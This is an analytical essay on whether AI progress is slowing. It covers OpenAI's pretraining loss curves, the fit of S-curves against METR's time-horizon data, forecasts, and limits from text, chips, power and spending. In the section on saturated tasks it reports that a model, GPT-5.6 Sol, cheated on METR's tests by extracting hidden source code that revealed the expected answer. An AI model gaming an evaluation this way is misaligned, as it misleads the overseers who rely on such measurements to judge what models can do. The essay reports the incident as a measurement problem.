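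The best check is the loss curve of another company, Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, published the curve on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's reading of the curve, which is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

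The two companies used different test data, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the bend is less likely to be purely an artefact, because a similar one appears on both sets of test data. The comparison also suggests that the pretraining stall was largely specific to OpenAI, which readers could not have known from the headlines of November 2024.

### Why pretraining stalled and restarted

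The simplest explanation is that OpenAI tried to build larger base models, failed for about two years, and then fixed its problems. Large runs can fail for ordinary reasons, such as unstable training, a bug or a poor mixture of data. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues for this explanation in *gw's Shortform*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends. GPT-6.2 came five or six months later, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time for several overlapping runs, each larger than the last, using computing power that had built up while pretraining was stuck.

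gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It seems the most likely explanation. It fits the timing, and it accounts for both the flat years and the sudden drop, whereas the alternatives mostly account for the drop.

The scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute the drop required. The floor for OpenAI's test code is unknown. If it is 0.5, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would need about 19 times the compute, and if it is 0.6, about 73 times. These estimates use constants that Hoffmann's team fitted to ordinary text, which may not carry over to code. At the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute that Ord's figures imply, such increases would take 14 to 21 months, and OpenAI had about three years. If these guesses are anywhere near right, the fall needed no unusual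 breakthrough and is easier to explain than the delay.

Some people had expected this. One contributor to the discussion around tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* thought that pretraining was only on hold until companies finished bigger clusters of chips, and that work had moved to later stages of training because researchers could try out ideas there more quickly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining had become boring and attention had gone elsewhere. Raschka treats OpenAI's curve as confirmation that there was never a plateau, but this is too generous in OpenAI's case, because GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4. Raschka would also like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which could show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

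The bend can be explained without assuming that AI systems had begun to speed up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast. Even if that is correct, it would at most roughly double the rate at which better methods reduce loss, which is much less than a factor of seven. Much of the research that went into Spud also dates from 2024 and 2025, when AI systems were far less useful as researchers. They may well have helped with the models that came later in 2026.

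### How ability rose while loss stood still

Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and the end of 2025, although their loss hardly fell. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, released in April 2025, had similar loss, but GPT-4o scores about 127 on Epoch's ECI and o3 about 149. That gain of about 22 points in under a year is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, which scores 130, and GPT-5, which scores 150.

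The gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, neither of which can show up in loss figures for base models. Loss is also measured on immediate predictions of a fixed text, so a model cannot benefit from working through a problem first.

A base model that solves a hard mathematical problem in one attempt out of 100 looks incompetent to someone who asks once. But 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and a developer can run thousands. Reinforcement learning rewards the steps that led to the successes, and the trained model may then solve such problems most of the time, even though the base model's loss has not changed.

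Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it get at the knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Between 2023 and 2025, models of GPT-4's quality evidently held plenty of knowledge that nobody had yet learned to use. According to Techkoll, Kaplan saw the same thing at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes, the author dates the roughly twofold speed-up in index scores to 2024 for OpenAI and to late 2025 for Anthropic. OpenAI's speed-up therefore came in the middle of its pretraining stall.

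Ivanov's study suggests how much progress can come from outside pretraining. He fitted the ECI scores of his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The scores of the best open models as a group rose by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that pace (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) did not depend on better prediction.

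In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a break at that point. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let models write a lot, so improving either ability can raise a model's score. The researchers suggest that better use of tokens accounted for most of OpenAI's progress while loss was flat, and that better prediction accounted for more of it in 2026, so the total rose without an obvious break.

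METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis fits the case of GPT-4o and o3 well, but the indices would also show no break if Ord were right and the fall in loss were partly an artefact. Testing models with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens might separate the two explanations. Scores on that test should turn upwards in early 2026 if the METR researchers are right, but not if the curve is an artefact.

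### Right about pretraining, wrong about progress

The reports of November 2024 were substantially correct about OpenAI. The company's standard models then were hardly better at predicting code than GPT-4 had been 20 months earlier. The larger model did predict code better, but it soon disappointed customers. Altman's denial was misleading about OpenAI's pretraining, though it turned out to be a good forecast of what AI would be able to do.

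The mistake was to generalise from one company to pretraining as a whole, and then from pretraining to AI. Anthropic's loss was still falling. OpenAI had released o1 in September 2024, two months before the reports, so evidence of another route to better models was already public. Sutskever was more careful than many who quoted him. He talked about the end of pretraining "as we know it" and about looking for the next thing to scale, but did not predict that AI would stop improving. Even this narrower claim has held up poorly so far, because OpenAI's pretraining gains returned in 2026. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

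In 2022 Marcus objected that the scaling trend might break down and that predicting words is the wrong thing to measure. The trend did not break down for good, since loss fell within a year of his essay and again in 2026. His second objection has held up better, though hardly in the way he meant it. Kaplan, whose scaling laws Marcus was criticising, now also says that loss misses much of what makes models capable. But Marcus feared that loss would improve while real ability did not, and at OpenAI ability improved for nearly three years while loss did not.

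Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

It is still unclear whether progress has sped up across all kinds of tasks. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability when reasoning models arrived, but those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

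## Whether trend lines can show a plateau coming

People judge whether AI progress is about to level off by plotting ability against release date, fitting a curve and extending it. Researchers who expect a plateau often use the same data as those who expect continued growth. They can disagree because growth that will soon flatten looks almost the same as growth that won't, until the flattening is well under way.

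### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Many technologies improve along an S-curve: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic curve. Let x be the value that uninterrupted exponential growth would have reached by some date, and let K be the ceiling. The S-curve's value on that date is

y = Kx / (K + x)

While x is small compared with K, K + x is almost equal to K, so y is almost equal to x. The ceiling barely affects the early data, so they contain very little information about it. If two technologies start on the same exponential, but one has a ceiling of 10 and the other a ceiling of 1,000, their early data will look almost the same.

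| Exponential | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 23% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90% |

When the exponential reaches 10, the first technology is at its midpoint, having made half the progress it will ever make. It has only then fallen a factor of two behind the exponential, and measurements of AI are often less accurate than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Measurements this imprecise could easily fail to distinguish a model at the midpoint of an S-curve from one on an exponential.

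*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR does not fit S-curves partly because, with data only from the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is weaker evidence against a plateau than it sounds, because a slowdown would be hard to see before the curve's midpoint.

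Whether AI has "passed the inflection point" also depends partly on the scale of the graph. On an ordinary axis, a logistic curve bends upwards until its midpoint and downwards afterwards. On a logarithmic axis, where exponential growth is a straight line, the same curve bends downwards from the start, so it has no inflection point. A long flat stretch is much better evidence of a plateau than a bend is, because it is flat on either axis.

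### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Most of this argument is about METR's time horizons. David Rein, who helped develop the measure, described the tasks behind it in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An easy one is picking which of several files probably contains a password, which takes a person a few seconds. A harder one is writing a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small data file. One of the hardest is repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numerical codes it uses for words, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

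For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. Success on individual tasks is less random than the formula implies. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months.

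In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that a plateau fits these data about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. If this curve is right, growth had been slowing for eight months when the paper came out.

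They also proposed a mechanism. In their second model, ability is the product of a base model's ability and the boost from training it to reason:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Base ability, b, and reasoning quality, r, each follow a separate S-curve over release date d, and r is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The fit put the midpoint of the base-ability curve at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. The fitted curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

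A theorem in the paper shows how a series of plateaus could look like exponential growth. It concerns the product of k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time. Before the first midpoint, every factor grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). Each factor stops contributing once it flattens, and after the last midpoint the product stays between a quarter and 1. With three factors, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to almost nothing. Until the last factor flattens, the product still grows exponentially over each stretch, so an observer could easily miss that most of the factors have already flattened.

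This resembles what happened at OpenAI, where reasoning raised ability while pretraining loss did not change. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they wanted to show that forecasts of it were fragile.

Their statistical evidence for a plateau is weak, though. They tested each curve on the same 15 points they had used to fit it, which, as they acknowledged, favours flexible formulas. They also measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the horizon's logarithm. On their scale, a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a one-minute horizon, so the last few models largely determine which curve fits best.

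The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But an exponential version of the two-part model scored 2,875, even though METR's exponential is a special case of it, with γ₂ set to zero. A general formula can't fit worse than its special case if both are fitted to minimise the same error. These were fitted to minimise different errors, so the scores mostly reflect that difference.

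On a single S-curve or the theorem's product of S-curves, the doubling time can only lengthen. But in August 2025, two months after the supposed midpoint, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. The two-part model avoids this problem because reasoning enters it late.

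Later measurements count heavily against the simple S-curve. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint, so a curve passing close to GPT-5's result of 2 hours 17 minutes must have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 4 hours 50 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared. Eleven days after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and even the lower end of that model's interval is above the ceiling.

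The two-part model held up longer because it predicted no visible slowdown before July 2026. METR updated its chart in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The predicted flattening has not appeared, although a few months is a short test.

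Ge and colleagues could reply that they predicted a plateau only if no breakthrough as large as reasoning followed, and that the renewed gains from pretraining in 2026 were such a breakthrough. That is a fair defence, but it makes the forecast depend on whether researchers will find something new, which we cannot predict from the curve.

### Testing curves on data they have not seen

In a stricter test from April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each of four measures. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI used them to predict the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over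 the following six months.

On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, one straight line did best, possibly because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working within that test's tight limits on attempts and tools.

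The study provides good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but none of its eight curves had a ceiling, so it did not compare continued growth with an approaching plateau. Ge and colleagues would also expect roughly a jump followed by a steeper line while reasoning was in the fast part of its S-curve. The two studies largely agree about the past but disagree about the future because of assumptions that the data could not yet test.

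The index has not levelled off since. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. From September 2024 until then, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so the record rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5's release, or about 19 points a year.

Small differences on this scale mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, while the November newsletter gives it 169. The three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the earlier trend. Astra's scores also varied by subject. It scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

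Even people who agree that progress has sped up can draw different lines through the same scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which also fits the data well. The two lines can lead to different forecasts, because a jump from a larger model may not happen again. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration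 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### When the tasks become too easy

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. It added longer ones in January 2026, but in its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. Since May, its chart has included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A horizon estimate depends on failures as well as successes. When a model completes nearly everything, the point where the fitted curve drops to 50% success depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one or two results can move it a long way. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest pace. A real slowdown could therefore go unnoticed for much of a year.

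Cheating added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which it cheated.

In November METR published a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks are much longer, and some are open-ended. But few people have done them, so most of the human completion times are estimates, and the figure of a working week for Astra is rough. Huxiu (虎嗅网) had earlier quoted 12 hours for the same model.

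The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the error grew with task length, which would make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

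The same multiple of human time can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in horizons may therefore have come from models getting through this easy range, but later growth can't have, since the leading models were already past it.

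A plateau could also begin in work that these charts hardly cover. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on Epoch AI's own office work, including the two at the top of the ECI.

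*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that the charts mislead. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on work that takes a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

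A large gap in level doesn't by itself suggest a plateau, because growth can still be rapid. Naam's more relevant finding is that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is weak evidence, and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would keep the measured horizon down. But if that horizon stayed nearly flat for another year or two on comparable tasks, it would be better evidence of a plateau in useful ability than any curve fitted to benchmarks.

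### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a larger underestimate, on tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they estimated Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

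*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of an imminent plateau, but it can't rule one out.

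The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very fast progress. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had become wary of relying on time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be.

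After METR's report on Anthropic, the group shortened its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected that AI would become good enough in 2027 to replace a company's human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

A broader panel gave much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

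Because of that assumption, the panel did not necessarily think the milestone was more likely than not by these years. The median superforecaster gave it an 80% chance of ever happening, which, combined with a median year of 2047, implies only about a 40% chance by then.

The same panel expected much faster progress in software. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80% of the time by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and the median expert expected this by 2030. The superforecasters expected another 19 years to pass between AI reliably completing day-long programming tasks and AI outperforming humans in every desk job. They answered in April and May, before Astra's release and the autumn's mathematical results, so their forecasts may have changed since.

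## Data, chips, power and money

Most forecasts of continued progress assume that developers will keep enlarging their training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. Ten more years at that rate would multiply compute by almost ten million, so growth has to slow at some point. How soon it slows depends on supplies of text, chips, electricity and money, and on what developers can substitute when one runs short.

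### Text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. Two years later they revised the forecast, because well-filtered web pages had proved to be good training material and developers could usefully train models on the same text several times. They now predicted that public human-written text would run out between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, still quotes that range, and notes that leading researchers have publicly claimed the good text is already exhausted. It is too early to judge the revised forecast.

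Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (August 2024) estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. The largest known training sets then had about 15 trillion. Hoffmann's recipe uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so 500 trillion tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (25 × 10^12) × (500 × 10^12), or 7.5 × 10^28 operations. That is 150 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it will increase 150 times in just over three years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so at that rate web text would be enough until about the end of 2028.

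The text could run out sooner. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers train them on much more text than the recipe's amount, up to 100 times more according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). A developer would exhaust the 500 trillion tokens at 7.5 × 10^27 operations if it used ten times as many tokens per parameter as the recipe, and at 7.5 × 10^26, barely more than Grok 4 used, if it used 100 times as many. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that a leading model of 2026 has enough data and that one built in 2028 will need 4.5 times as much as is available.

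Images and video are one substitute for text. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add about as much data as all the text on the web. But nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from video, and the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Epoch AI's full range for 2030 is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a 50-fold difference. Figures near the top assume a generous count of text and images, a stock that doubles by 2030, 100 tokens per image, and ten passes over the data left after filtering.

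### Text written by machines

Models can also write their own training data. The best-known warning against this comes from a 2024 experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the output was nonsense, a failure they called model collapse. It happens largely because a sample of a model's output can leave out rare content. If a phrase occurs in one sentence in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears, and then the next model cannot learn it.

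Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers have no reason to throw the original data away. They worked out what happens in linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models. When each generation's synthetic data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, n. When it is added to the existing pile, the error grows only as

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

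which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Model collapse is therefore a real effect of a procedure that developers can avoid.

Keeping synthetic data from harming a model is easier than using it to replace missing real text. The AI Index found that mixing real and synthetic data can make pretraining five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had narrow tasks. As of April 2026, Stanford HAI saw no definitive evidence that synthetic data could fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Synthetic data is more useful in later stages of training, and in mathematics and programming, where a computer can discard wrong answers. Companies publish little about their methods, so the public evidence may well lag behind practice.

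Generating synthetic data would also take compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current best one. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested that giving the current model ten times the usual compute to reason makes its output about as good as the bigger model's would be. The current model has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, and for a model of a given size, generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. Generating the training set would therefore take about as much compute as the training itself (10 / (3.2 × 3) ≈ 1). That would double the total compute needed, which at recent rates of compute growth would set a developer back by about five months. The calculation assumes that the generated text is as good as fresh human text, and Epoch AI calls it very speculative.

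### Better data instead of more

Patel and Han's experiment suggests that the quality of data has mattered more than people assumed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using combinations of the two. The oldest combination was GPT-2's design with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had voted for. The newest was the OLMo-2 recipe with Ultra-FineWeb, a collection filtered by a program trained to identify pages that improve a model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because comparing loss would not have been fair when the training texts differed.

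At 10^19 operations, the newer data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and the newer recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the threefold yearly gain from better methods that Ord cites for the industry.

However, these models were tiny, and Grok 4's training run was 50 million times larger. A small network can store little, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected data. Patel and Han suspect that a very large one does better with everything remotely useful, because strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. They also think new designs are valuable mainly because they keep large runs from breaking down, which an experiment at this scale cannot measure. If better data has driven most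 of the progress in pretraining, a shortage of new text would be more serious than the scaling formula implies, because cleaning can only improve a fixed collection so much. Patel and Han say they have no active reason to think synthetic data won't fill the gap.

### Chips and power

According to the 2024 study, developers could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030 if they wanted to. That is 10,000 times the number used to train GPT-4.

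| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power was the tightest constraint in Epoch AI's study. The study started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips that drew 27 megawatts, including cooling and networking. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, arithmetic with shorter numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, which is more than most large power stations produce.

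Two years on, construction has kept up with the study's forecast that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts available for AI by 2030. AI data centres worldwide had reached 29.6 gigawatts by this spring, according to Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes, the country has about half the forecast capacity with four years to go. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Training runs have also grown on schedule. The largest in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, so fourfold yearly growth would give a little over 10^27 by late 2026, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for a leading model of this year.

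The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the whole site worked on one model for 100 days at 40% of full speed, it would perform about 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as Grok 4's training run. Reaching the study's target of 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would take a further 40-fold increase, or 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown at that rate since 2024. The target therefore looks attainable even if the annual growth multiple for training runs falls to half its recent level.

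Growth in training compute will probably slow. Leading companies have outgrown the supply of chips partly by taking a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company that starts with an eighth and doubles its share every year would have all of it in three years. Developers have also been training for longer, which has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. That trend has a limit, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is finished. In *Longest training run*, Epoch AI expects the end of the trend to slow growth after 2027 unless companies add chips faster. A gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces a forecast by Epoch AI that no site would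 be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

Local opposition could make this worse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the week of the November 2026 elections. Companies can still build elsewhere, or pay for their own gas and solar plants, which Epoch AI thought they could do within three to five years. It put the cost of power infrastructure at about 40% of the cost of the chips. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity too, so this is more likely to cause delay than to set a limit.

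### Delays inside a training run

More chips do not always make a training run faster. A model learns from text in batches and must finish one before starting the next. Each batch passes through the network's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips must exchange results at every layer. Epoch AI put the minimum time at about 110 microseconds per layer for eight chips in one server. If a future model has 1,000 layers and needs 120 microseconds for each, a batch takes at least 0.12 seconds however many chips there are. Nine months then allows about 200 million batches, or 12 quadrillion tokens at 60 million tokens per batch.

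Exchanges between servers are slower, and larger batches help only up to a point, after which the model learns less from each additional token. The study accounted for both and put the limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations, at least 15 times its 2030 target. Better wiring or models with fewer layers could raise that limit.

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making large models run on modest hardware, thinks physical limits are much closer. In a December 2025 essay, he argued that computing consists largely of moving numbers from memory to where the arithmetic happens, and that larger memories are unavoidably slower and farther away. Shrinking transistors improves the arithmetic more than the movement of data. By his account, general improvement in chip performance per dollar ended around 2018, and later gains came from tricks that work only once, such as calculating with 8-bit or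 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Since each equal step in ability needs exponentially more resources, he expected scaling to last perhaps one or two more years.

Dan Fu, who works on software for AI chips, replied that recent training runs had used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that the models then on sale reflected older hardware. Later measurements support Fu so far. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. This pattern fits the occasional jumps that Dettmers describes, but it doesn't suggest the jumps have ended. Software has also helped. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its compute grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much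 work.

Dettmers is right that using fewer bits per number cannot keep improving chips, because four bits can be halved only twice. But if chips stopped improving, that alone would not stop developers from buying more of them.

### What the growth costs

Let training compute grow by a factor g each year and the performance of a dollar's worth of chips by a factor p. Spending on the largest run must then grow by g/p, and the time it takes to become 1,000 times as expensive is

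T = ln 1000 / ln(g/p)

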